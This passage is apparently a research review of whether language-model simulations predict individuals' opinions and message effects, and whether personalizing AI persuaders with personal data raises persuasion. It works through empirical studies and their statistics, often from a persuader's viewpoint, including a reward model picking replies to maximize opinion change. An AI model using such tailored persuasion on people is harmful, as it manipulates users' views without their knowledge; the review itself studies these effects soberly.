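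Kolluri and colleagues used the collection of 210 experiments to train their model. In experiments it hadn't trained on, the model explained 1.8 percent of the variance in deviations, about the same as an ordinary model without such training. Training on two other sets of human answers made predictions in the new studies vary almost as much as real answers do, but the added variation largely didn't match real differences between people. In both datasets, the trained models recovered less of what was distinctive about each person than the untrained ones did.

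### Why the results differ

Simulated respondents appear to predict people's opinions nearly as well as people themselves can in one set of results, but little better than an opinion poll in the other. Both sets of results are correct, and there are several possible reasons for the difference.

The choice of score is the best-established reason for the different results. The original Twin-2K-500 study and Peng and colleagues used the same participants and the same kind of simulated respondent. The first relied on accuracy relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers, and predicting the average answer to each question for everyone does well on that measure. Peng and colleagues added a correlation across people, which such predictions can't raise. Park and colleagues also report high correlations, but they calculate them across questions for each person, which rewards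 a model for predicting that most people score higher on some traits than on others. With demographics alone, their simulations had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits, yet the predictions were no closer to the actual scores than giving everyone the average scores.

Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though. The richest simulations in the interview study beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, while the models that Ahn and colleagues examined lost to a comparable baseline. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) simulated 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested the simulations on 183 held-back questions. Their best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times what Peng and colleagues found on essentially the same measure.

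How well a model predicts someone's answers also depends on the subject of the questions. On the ten Twin-2K-500 questions that asked whether people supported particular policies, the model recovered question-specific differences worth 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations, compared with 0.4 points on 29 questions about other things. People's stable differences were about as large in both sets of questions, at 55.7 and 49.7 points, so the model captured about a quarter of what it could have on policy and less than a hundredth elsewhere. Since the people, the model and the personal data were the same, this is strong evidence that some opinions are far easier to predict than others. The General Social Survey contains many questions about politics and religion, which may help explain why the interview study did so well.

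But Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others. Perhaps their political studies asked about less familiar things than support for a policy. People's views on policies tend to go together, so a model given several of someone's views can predict another fairly well. Those views would help less in predicting how the person reacts to an unusual situation invented by a researcher. Neither team has tested this guess.

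The personal data probably matter in a similar way. The German survey covers work, family and household life, and the questions held back came from the same survey. Park and colleagues gave their model answers to closely related questions, along with an interview that covered many of the same subjects. In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, the model often had to use personality tests and reasoning puzzles to predict opinions about, say, hiring algorithms. Within a single study, more data clearly help. Accuracy in the interview study was 12.4 points higher in the simulation with interviews and surveys than in the demographic one, and Kinzinger and Hartmann's results improved as they added information, though by less and less. Nobody has shown that differences in the data account for the differences between studies.

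Even when the records contain useful information, a language model may fail to use it. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the same Twin-2K-500 records, and it explained 15.4 percent of the variance in deviations, almost three times as much as the language model. The statistical model had an advantage because it could learn how each trait relates to the answer from other participants' responses to the same question. Still, the records must contain at least that much information about the person. In the interview study, however, Claude Opus 5.5 got 72.8 percent of the answers right without this advantage, about the same as the 72.6 percent for a statistical method that had it.

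Newer models do not necessarily predict a particular person's answers better. When Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on their new studies, neither did better overall than GPT-4.1. The highest figure in the table from Ahn and colleagues comes from GPT-3, a 2020 model, predicting political attitudes. Kinzinger and Hartmann got their high correlation from Qwen 3, an open-weight model. These comparisons suggest that the questions and the data matter more than the model. Claude Opus 5.5 is much more capable than GPT-4.1, let alone the smaller version of it behind the Twin-2K-500 results, so running it on the studies by Peng and colleagues would test this directly.

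A political persuader is nearer to the favorable end of this range than a company that wants to know how customers will react to a new product. The persuader often wants to change opinions about policies, and many people have told a chatbot or a social network something about their politics. A model with that information could probably estimate Ana's current opinion on a tax fairly well, but it would be much worse at predicting how she reacts to things she has never discussed, which may include the persuader's arguments.

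## Whether accuracy about answers carries over to effects

A user model that estimates Ana's opinion on a tax fairly well might still be badly wrong about how an argument would change it. To see whether the two kinds of accuracy go together, researchers have to measure both on the same simulated people. Li and Ji did this with data from a climate experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants received either one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to a future generation, or none. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees, up to eight, each person got planted by working on a task.

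Li and Ji gave three language models a profile of each participant, with details such as age, country, politics and household appliances. If the real person had gone through an intervention, the models also got the intervention's text. The models predicted the person's score on each outcome, from 0 to 100. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two ordinary regressions to the same kind of information.

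| | Average error on a person's score (points) | Average error on an intervention's average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted people's scores almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting average effects were about twice as large. An error of 9 points would be a serious problem for a persuader, because an opinion column or video advertisement usually has an effect of about 5 points. If the climate interventions had effects of that size, predicting no effect for any of them would have been more accurate than all three models.

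Errors on answers and errors on effects can come apart because a predicted effect is a difference between two averages:

error in the predicted effect = average error with the message − average error without it

A model that predicts everyone's opinion 20 points too high, whether or not they got a message, still gets the message's effect exactly right. A model that is 3 points too high for people who got the message and 3 points too low for everyone else predicts individuals' opinions much more accurately, but its estimate of the effect is 6 points too high. Because messages account for so little of the variation in opinions, this error barely changes a score for accuracy about individuals.

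The comparison favors the regressions in one respect. Li and Ji trained them on other participants in the same experiment, separately for each intervention, so the regressions, unlike the language models, had in effect seen the results. In another respect, the comparison favors the language models. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, each combination has only about 80 people. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, chance alone puts the measured effect about 4 points away from the true one, so even a perfect forecaster would appear to be off by that much. The regressions' errors were close to this minimum.

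### Choosing a simulation by how realistic it looks

A company that wants to simulate the effect of a new message has no results to check the simulation against, so it will probably choose the setup that best reproduces answers it already has. Li and Ji tried this with 5,093 people who had not gone through any intervention. Showing the language model the real answers of six similar people gave the best fit. In the full experiment, this prompt gave the smallest errors on people's scores for all three models, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

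Another prompt told the model to work out the person's environmental values and sense of obligation before predicting anything. It improved the estimated effects in 8 of the 9 combinations and reduced the average error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. Someone choosing the prompt that best fit people's answers would not reliably have picked it. Fit was also a poor guide to which countries' simulated effects could be trusted, since the correlation across countries between error in predicting answers and error in estimating effects was only 0.10.

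Li and Ji think part of the problem is that language models tie people's actions too closely to their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and planting trees was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in the answers simulated by GPT-4o mini and 0.75 with the prompt about values. An intervention that raises a simulated person's belief will therefore tend to raise their tree planting too, whether or not real people would plant more.

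This can't be the main source of the errors, because the prompt with the tightest link between belief and action also gave the most accurate effects. Telling the model to treat attitudes and behavior separately increased the error on tree planting for all three interventions that Li and Ji tried it on. They also rewrote the interventions to argue against climate action. The predicted effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but those on tree planting followed no consistent pattern, so the model's predictions of behavior don't seem to have responded sensibly to the argument.

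GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku were small, cheap models even when new, and current models may well do better. Li and Ji found the same weak relationship in two more experiments with 20,785 participants, but these were also about climate change. Their study measured the size of each error rather than whether the models ranked the effects correctly, so the results are compatible with the Nature study, in which GPT-4 ranked effects well.

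### Effects in the right order but far too large

Park and colleagues used a much more capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, and knew far more about each person. Their 1,052 participants and the simulated respondents took part in the same five experiments from published psychology studies, including one on whether people judge a harm to be worse when someone intended it. The researchers measured each effect using Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

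The effects in simulations built from interviews and surveys had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones, but they were too large by a median factor of 4.9. In simulations built only from demographic facts, they were too large by a factor of 8.2. More information about people therefore made the sizes more realistic, but it didn't noticeably improve the ranking of the effects. Simulations built from a short paragraph that participants had written about themselves ranked the effects about as well as those built from two-hour interviews.

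By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.92 across only five experiments is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. Park and colleagues also chose experiments with effects large enough to detect with about a thousand people, which leaves out effects as small as those of many political messages.

Some of the exaggeration is because simulated people resemble each other too much. Cohen's d divides the difference between the groups by the spread of the answers, so halving the spread doubles d even if the difference is right. On the General Social Survey, answers from the demographic simulations had 70 percent of the real spread, and answers from the richest simulations had 87 percent. If the same was true in the experiments, the narrow spread would inflate effects by factors of only 1.4 and 1.15. In that case, most of the exaggeration must come from the simulations predicting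 stronger reactions than people actually have.

A persuader could correct for exaggerated predictions by dividing every predicted effect by the same number, provided the exaggeration is stable. One of the five experiments suggests it isn't. The real participants showed no detectable effect (d = 0.04), and the two kinds of simulation that included interviews showed no significant effect. But the demographic simulations showed a significant positive effect and the simulations built from survey answers showed a significant negative one, and dividing both by the same number would leave them with opposite signs.

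### New designs and random assignment

Simulations may do better on experiments that resemble ones in the training text. Peng and colleagues found that their simulated respondents showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing, in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. The researchers think the models had learned the classic result from published work. Memory can't explain everything, because GPT-4 also predicted unpublished experiments well in the Nature study. Still, a new argument, like a new experimental design, may not resemble anything in the training text, so simulations may be worse at predicting its effect.

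Peng and colleagues also found that simulated respondents tracked differences between people less well when different participants saw different versions of a question. They connect this to earlier evidence that language models struggle to treat such variation as random. Suppose a prompt describes Ana and adds that she has just read a column in favor of a flat tax. In an experiment, reading the column is unrelated to Ana's existing views because she was assigned to it at random, but in ordinary text, people who read such columns tend to like flat taxes already. A model that has learned this association will predict a more favorable answer partly because it infers that Ana already liked flat taxes. Its estimate of the column's effect would then include the existing views that lead people to read such columns.

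### Ninety-one matches with nothing in them

A persuader who wants to tailor messages has to know which people respond most. Zhu and colleagues checked whether simulations can predict this by using GPT-4o to simulate three foreign policy experiments, with survey-based profiles of the original participants. One experiment described the same policy choice in terms of either lives lost or lives saved. The simulations correctly classified all three average effects as positive, negative or undetectable for people deciding alone, and got the direction right in five of six comparisons for people deciding in groups.

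The researchers then tested whether each effect on people deciding alone depended on their characteristics, such as demographics, attitudes and personality. This gave 108 combinations of an experiment and a characteristic. The simulated and human results agreed in 91 of them (84 percent), in every case because neither showed a significant difference. In the other 17, a significant difference appeared in only one set of results, six times among the people and 11 times in the simulations.

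A forecaster who always answered that the characteristic makes no difference would have been right in 102 of the 108 cases, or 94 percent, which is better than the simulations' agreement rate of 84 percent. But the result isn't strong evidence that simulations are bad at this. With the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about five differences in 108 tests, and the human data contained six. There may have been no real differences to predict, as one would expect if most people are moved by the same things.

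Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the simulations improved estimates of average effects made from real data. They estimated the effects from a quarter of the human participants, with and without the simulated ones, and compared both estimates with the results from the full sample. The average error was about 0.085 with the simulations and 0.086 without them. The method automatically sets the weight given to the simulations, which was typically only 0.11 or 0.12, where 1 would mean using them in full.

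### Which reply changes a person's mind

On ChangeMyView, people award a delta to report that a reply changed their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. Eight language models were given the replies one at a time and asked to play the person who wrote the post and answer whether the reply had changed that person's view.

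Half of the replies had succeeded, so a coin flip would be right 50 percent of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9 percent of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, 53.9 percent. The test is hard and relevant because each person appears equally often with a reply that worked and one that didn't, so a model can't do well merely by recognizing open-minded people. It has to identify which reply suits the person, or which is better overall.

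The models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with the people. They shared some of the people's preferences, such as for longer replies and replies with links. But people were more often persuaded by replies that raised points their own post hadn't mentioned, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the post. A persuader who used these models to choose arguments would tend to pick ones that repeat what people already think.

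These models had no information about the person beyond the post. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's earlier Reddit posts and comments would improve predictions. They trained one language model to search this history for useful material and another to summarize it in a short profile. The training rewarded profiles that led to correct predictions about deltas. None of the people in the test appeared in the training data.

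They scored the predictions with F1, because few comments on the forum earn a delta, and a model that always predicts failure would get high accuracy for doing nothing. For deltas, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × correctly predicted successes / (predicted successes + real successes)

Suppose 10 comments out of 100 earn a delta. A model that predicts eight successes and gets three right has an F1 of 6/18, or 33 percent. A model that predicts 20 successes and gets seven right has an F1 of 14/30, or 47 percent. Llama 3.3 70B had the same two scores, 33 percent without any history and 47 percent with the trained profiles.

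In this example, the second model's predictions of success are no more reliable than the first's. Seven of its 20 are correct, compared with three of the first model's eight, and it scores higher because it predicts success more often. The researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on how readily a model predicts success. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a comment that earned a delta than to one that didn't, and guessing gives 0.5.

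| Model making the prediction | F1 without history | F1 with trained profile | AUC without history | AUC with trained profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

By this measure, the profiles helped the two Llama models slightly but didn't help GPT-4o mini. Profiles that weren't trained for the task did worse. Demographic profiles, for instance, cut GPT-4o mini's F1 to about 0.08. This is consistent with the idea that a good general description of a person may not capture what would persuade them.

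Even the small gains may not reflect knowledge of which argument suits whom. Some people award deltas often and others hardly ever do. A profile that reveals this raises the AUC, but it doesn't help a persuader choose between two comments for the same person. Scoring the profiles on matched pairs like those of Lin Chen's team would separate knowing who is persuadable from knowing which argument would persuade them.

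The profiles also may not have captured anything real about how people think. Sejun Park and colleagues rated how useful each item in a person's history was for predicting deltas, separately for each of the three models. The ratings for different models were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.08. If a post from years ago showed what changes someone's mind, it would probably help more than one model.

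### Opinions before and after

Deltas come from people who chose to post on a forum and from repliers who chose what to write. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. In it, 391 people in the United Kingdom gave their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight loss drugs. They then read three Reddit comments on each subject, gave their opinions again, and rated how convincing the comments were. Six language models were given the same comments and simulated each participant from demographic and personality data.

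The models failed to predict people's later opinions when they also had to estimate the initial ones. When the researchers supplied the real initial opinions, the predictions of five of the six models showed no overall lean in either direction, and their average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 points on the five-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, had the smallest of these errors. Adding the demographic and personality data made no consistent difference.

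Knowing the starting opinion makes this task much easier than it looks, because many people didn't change their answer. The pattern of the changes is more informative. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. A persuader who trusted the simulation would expect almost everyone to shift a little, when in fact many people didn't change their opinions and some changed them a lot. The persuader would want to know which people changed a lot.

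The models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. People disagreed strongly, and some ranked a comment first that others ranked last, while the models' rankings varied much less. The disagreement among people is some evidence against the idea that everyone is moved by the same things, although calling an argument convincing isn't the same as being moved by it.

Every participant read comments, so the study measured how much people's answers changed but not how much of that change the comments caused. Some people would have given a different answer the second time without reading the comments. A model that failed to predict those changes could be just as useful to a persuader.

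### Ratings of messages

Asking people what they think of a message is much easier than measuring its effect on them. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, used such ratings from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30. Each smoker rated ten messages about quitting on questions such as how helpful the message would be for resisting a craving. The simulated respondents, given a profile of the person and seven of the ratings, predicted the other three. Their predictions on a five-point scale were exactly right 45 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the question. Methods that didn't use the person's own earlier ratings reached at most 39 percent.

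The seven ratings may explain the whole advantage. Han and colleagues acknowledge that some people call nearly everything "very helpful" while others rarely give praise. A simulation can learn that habit from seven examples without learning which messages suit the person. The natural comparison would predict each person's most common rating, but none of the simpler methods did that.

A correct prediction of how someone will rate a message may still be a poor prediction of the message's effect. A smoker who has already decided to quit next week may rate every message extremely helpful, though none of them affects whether she quits. Another smoker may dismiss a message as patronizing and then remember it at the next cigarette. In a 2018 article, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe examined whether ratings of persuasiveness identify the messages that persuade more. Han and colleagues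 cite it when they caution that ratings may not fully capture a message's impact on behavior. They also cite a review that found a link between ratings and later changes in beliefs and intentions. That link concerns messages and audiences in general, however, and is little evidence of whether Ana's ratings reveal what works on her.

### Customers who say no

Studying real spending decisions avoids the problem with ratings. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a match for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of the conversations. Chen had a language model write the customer's next message at up to three points in each of 374 of these conversations, given the conversation so far and a demographic profile. Another language model classified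 the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

Customers who never bought resisted the agent in 25.1 percent of their real messages, but in only 13.5 percent of their simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. Simulated non-buyers were nearly twice as likely as real ones to be considering the purchase (40.1 percent compared with 21.9 percent). For customers who eventually bought, the simulated share of resisting messages was close to the real one.

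Chen concludes that language models can't predict which customers will leave without buying, but the comparison exaggerates this failure. It sorts customers by what they did later, which gives their real messages an advantage that no simulation could match. Suppose that, at some point in a conversation, half of all customers will write "busy" and never buy, while the other half will ask about the price and then buy, and nothing said so far shows which is which. A perfect simulation would write "busy" half the time for everyone. Among the customers who never bought, it would therefore resist half as often as they really did, which is the main result Chen reports.

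However, a perfect simulation would also produce too many resistant messages for the buyers, and this one didn't. If we weight the two groups by their shares in the full set of conversations, about 22 percent of real messages and 13.5 percent of simulated ones were resistant, so the simulated customers were too agreeable overall, even after allowing for the unfair comparison.

Chen also told the model that the customer might be bored, impatient or uninterested, which removed most of the overall bias. The simulated non-buyers were then slightly too keen and the simulated buyers slightly too reluctant. Chen reads this as the same failure in a new place. But even a perfect simulation would show this pattern if it weren't given the outcome of the conversation, so the instruction may have worked better than he thinks.

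His most useful result for a persuader compares how real and simulated customers reacted to what the agent said, without sorting them by outcome. After a sales pitch, 45 percent of real customers were considering the purchase, compared with 75 percent of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the two percentages were almost the same. The error was largest for the tactics a persuader would most want to test. An agent trained on these simulated customers would learn to pitch early and often, and its training wouldn't show how many real customers leave as a result.

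### The comparison still missing

Researchers have compared simulations with people on the average effects of messages, the ranking of those effects, and what individuals say after a message. None of the studies above tests a user model's predictions of which people a message will affect more against a randomized experiment large enough to detect those differences, although Zhu and colleagues have begun to do so.

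In such an experiment, the user model would first predict a message's effect on each participant. The researchers would then send the message to a random half of the participants and compare its average effect among people with high and low predicted effects. If the model can predict who will respond more, the average effect should be larger in the high-prediction group. With several messages, the same design could test whether the model can predict which message works best for which people.

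The main obstacle to testing this is the number of people required. Suppose individual effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with them. If both follow bell curves, the average effect will be only about 1.4 points larger in the half of the sample with the higher predictions than in the other half. When opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment needs about 55,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, nearly as many as took part in the climate experiment. Asking people for their opinion beforehand would reduce the number to about 11,000 if the earlier answer accounts for 80 percent of the variation in the later one. The experiments that Zhu and colleagues used to look for such differences had 760 people deciding alone.

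## What happened when persuaders were told about the person

Several teams have given a language model personal information about a randomly chosen group of people and compared how much it persuaded them with how much it persuaded everyone else.

### Eleven comparisons

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. Most then discussed the statement with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position chosen in advance, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

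The researchers tried three methods of personalization. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the participant's initial rating and written explanation.

Another method was to fine-tune models, which means training them further, on earlier conversations that had been persuasive. About half of these conversations came with personal information about the participant. This included the rating and explanation, along with the participant's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and view of how important the issue was.

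The remaining method used a reward model, a second language model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's opinion most. In the personalized version, the reward model received the same information about the participant as the fine-tuned models did. This method is the simulate-and-choose procedure, using a reward model that learned from real changes of opinion in 56,283 earlier conversations.

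Averaged over all methods, personal information increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The gain is probably real, but it is small, about 5 percent of the 8.5-point effect the models had without the information.

Hackenburg and colleagues report 11 comparisons that differ in study, model type and training. The estimated gains range from −0.20 to 0.94 points. If the true gain were 0.43 points in every comparison, chance alone would make the estimates vary by about this much, so the results give no good reason to think one method worked better than another.

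The 0.43-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found is very hard to detect. The study's standard errors imply that final ratings had a standard deviation of about 16 points after accounting for initial ratings. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 43,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain that small. With 300 people, the estimated gain would have to exceed about 3.6 points to be statistically significant, which is more than eight times as large as the gain they found.

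### Why other studies found more, or nothing

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* tested single messages instead of conversations. GPT-4 wrote each message using demographic and political facts that the reader had just supplied. Among the 8,587 participants, tailored messages showed no advantage over untailored ones. This result is consistent with the larger study, because the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.43 points. Even if half of the participants had read tailored messages and half untailored ones, with opinions measured as precisely as in the conversations, the confidence interval would have extended almost 0.7 points to either side of the estimate.

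In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the persuader had personal information about the opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4 percent of the time with this information, and that its odds of persuading an opponent were 81.2 percent higher than those of a human without it. It concludes that personalization is a decisive factor.

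The two figures appear to be the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4 percent. The 64.4 percent is therefore not the share of opponents who changed their minds. More importantly, this result compares GPT-4 with personal information to people without it, so it also includes the effect of any other difference between GPT-4 and human debaters. Measuring the value of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

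*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists the study's two versions as separate comparisons with human debaters, each involving 300 participants. With samples of that size, one version could outperform people by a statistically significant margin while the other did not, even if the two were about equally persuasive.

The trials of matched messages by Matz, Teeny and colleagues are among the best evidence for psychological targeting, but they measured different things. The four studies had 1,788 participants and covered subjects such as exercise, environmental protection and charitable donations. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the outcomes included how persuasive or effective people found a message and how much they were willing to pay or donate. People may find a matched message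 more appealing without changing their opinions. Matching messages may also be easier for products, because an advertiser can emphasize whichever benefit the reader cares about, while a message in favor of a tax has to overcome the reasons someone already has for opposing it.

| Study | Participants | What it measured | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Political opinions after a conversation | The same models without personal information |
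| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Political opinions after one message | Untailored messages from GPT-4 |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Agreement after a debate | Human debaters without personal information |
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 | Ratings of messages, willingness to pay or donate | Messages without personalization |

Personality matching has also produced a positive result in politics. Researchers had a language model rate real political ads from Facebook by their appeal to people who are open to new experiences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*. They report in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) that messages can be written to resonate with people's personalities, which they consider a risk. But Argyle and co-authors (2025) found no evidence that tailored political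 messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one.

Some experiments lack the comparison needed to isolate the effect of personal information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a study of political chatbots in which everyone in the first three experiments got personalized answers, and only the fourth included a group that didn't. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) mentions a preprint in which personalized conversations with a chatbot led to higher donations than unpersonalized ones. But the unpersonalized conversations were about an unrelated subject, so the difference includes the effect of talking about giving at all.

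### Donation appeals and genetically modified food

Caffier and colleagues' own experiments are more informative because they compare personalized messages with generic and mismatched ones. The 658 participants in the first experiment and 642 in the second each saw six short social media posts from cancer charities, and could divide a bonus of ten cents between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Each personalized post was aimed at one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. A mismatched post was aimed at someone quite different from the reader. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, liberal woman.

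In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones, while mismatched posts raised less. In the second, personalized posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for mismatched ones. The advantage was statistically significant but was only about a quarter of a cent. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so better writing by the model can't explain why only the second found a gain. But the human writers were different, and in the second experiment they wrote personalized posts for people like themselves and competed for a prize.

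In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its personalized posts 4.93 and its mismatched posts 4.55. Personalizing the posts did not improve their ratings, but mismatching clearly lowered them. Donations followed a different pattern: when results for both kinds of writer were combined, personalizing increased donations and mismatching did not reduce them.

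The possibility of a penalty matters to a persuader whose user model makes mistakes. Suppose a correctly matched message gains g points over a generic one, a wrongly matched message loses l points, and the user model is right with probability p. Then

expected gain = p × g − (1 − p) × l

If a wrong guess about the person loses twice as much persuasion as a right guess gains (l = 2, g = 1), personalization helps only when the model is right more than two thirds of the time. Models that infer personal facts from text are often right less often than that. The model that guessed facts about ChatGPT users labeled almost half of the women as men. Errors in practice would usually do less harm than those in the donation experiments, where a mismatched post could be wrong about all four traits at once.

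In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the kind of personal information matters. They had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3. The chatbot had information about the person's demographics, how risky the person considered such food, both, or neither. Attitudes improved in all four groups, from an average of 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale.

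Attitudes improved by 0.06 points more with personalization based on demographics than without personalization, 0.11 more when it was based on risk perceptions, and 0.19 more when it was based on both. Only the last difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Xi and colleagues conclude that personalization works when it combines the two kinds of information.

The evidence for this is weak. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 points, which is too large to conclude that both kinds of information worked better than risk perceptions alone. The researchers tested three versions of personalization, and a p-value of 0.031 would not be significant after the usual correction for three tests. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gain with both kinds of information is 3.2 points, with a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 6.2. This interval includes gains as small as the one in the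 British experiments.

### Persuaders with richer information

These persuaders all had much less information about each person than the two-hour interviews behind the best simulated respondents provided. The study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes closer, though it is about advice rather than political opinions. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a summary of each person's answers to a survey about their life, personality and habits, which took a median of 26 minutes to complete. Another group's had summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third group's started fresh each day.

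People rated both personalized chatbots as considerably more personal. But after the first session, they reported being less inclined to take the personalized chatbots' advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. By the study's estimates, this gap closed by about half over the following days for the group whose chatbot had the survey.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport. This can't easily explain the first session in the group with conversation summaries, because there were no earlier conversations to summarize. Both personalized chatbots also had instructions on how to tailor their replies, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain the early difference. The instructions may have made the advice less welcome, regardless of what information the chatbot had.

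At the end of the study, participants did a task in which a chatbot suggested uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Neither kind of personalization made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many exploratory results and could easily be due to chance.

A much smaller experiment used information that people can't easily hide. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual reality headsets argue with a chatbot that opposed their views. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size after every reply. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 53 percent of these conversations, compared with 26 percent of the others. The average difference in opinion change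 was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

The chatbot with the measurements also had instructions to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The other chatbot had neither the data nor the instructions, and it asked more questions and had longer conversations. The experiment therefore can't show that the measurements themselves made the chatbot more persuasive. A fairer comparison would give both chatbots the same instructions but send one of them another person's measurements.

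### Weak information, poor use of it, or no better message

Personal information may add so little for several possible reasons. The information may reveal too little about the person, or the model may fail to use it to write a better message. There may also be no message that would work much better on this person than a good generic one. Richer data would help with the first problem and better models with the second, but neither would help with the third.

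The first explanation fits the study by Hackenburg and Margetts well. Demographic facts don't predict most people's opinions well, as Park and colleagues' interview study showed. GPT-4 also had political facts about each person, but knowing these is very different from knowing why someone opposes a particular policy.

It fits the later British experiments less well, because the models had each participant's own explanation of their opinion on the exact issue under discussion. That is probably more useful to a persuader than most of a long interview about someone's life. The advice study is also some evidence against it, since much richer data didn't make the chatbot more influential. But people may weigh advice about a friendship differently from an argument about taxes.

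A simulation provides some evidence that richer data would help. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a language model had more influence when it knew characteristics such as religious belief than when it knew only the user's previous answer. The researchers propose this as a hypothesis to test on people. Messages often affect simulated respondents more than real people, so the result doesn't show how large the difference would be in real conversations.

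A model can also have useful information and fail to use it. Before their main experiment, Wei and colleagues asked judges whether the model's replies showed adaptation to a person's emotions. The judges saw adaptation in 2.8 percent of cases when the model had only the physical measurements, and in 99.6 percent when it also had instructions to use them. Instructions can easily get a model to use the data visibly, but they don't guarantee that it uses the data well. A deeper problem, Hackenburg suggested in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), is that even the best models of the time couldn't always reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups. A model that misjudges what older rural women think, for example, will tailor its message to opinions they don't hold.

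The reward model provides a direct test of this explanation because it was trained on real changes of opinion to choose replies. In the second of the three British studies, personal information added 0.89 and 0.94 points when a reward model chose the replies of open-weight models, but only 0.25 and 0.02 points when it didn't. This would fit the idea that untrained models use the information poorly. But the difference could be due to chance, and in the third study, which used commercial models, the gain was smaller with the reward model (0.35 points) than without it (0.77 points).

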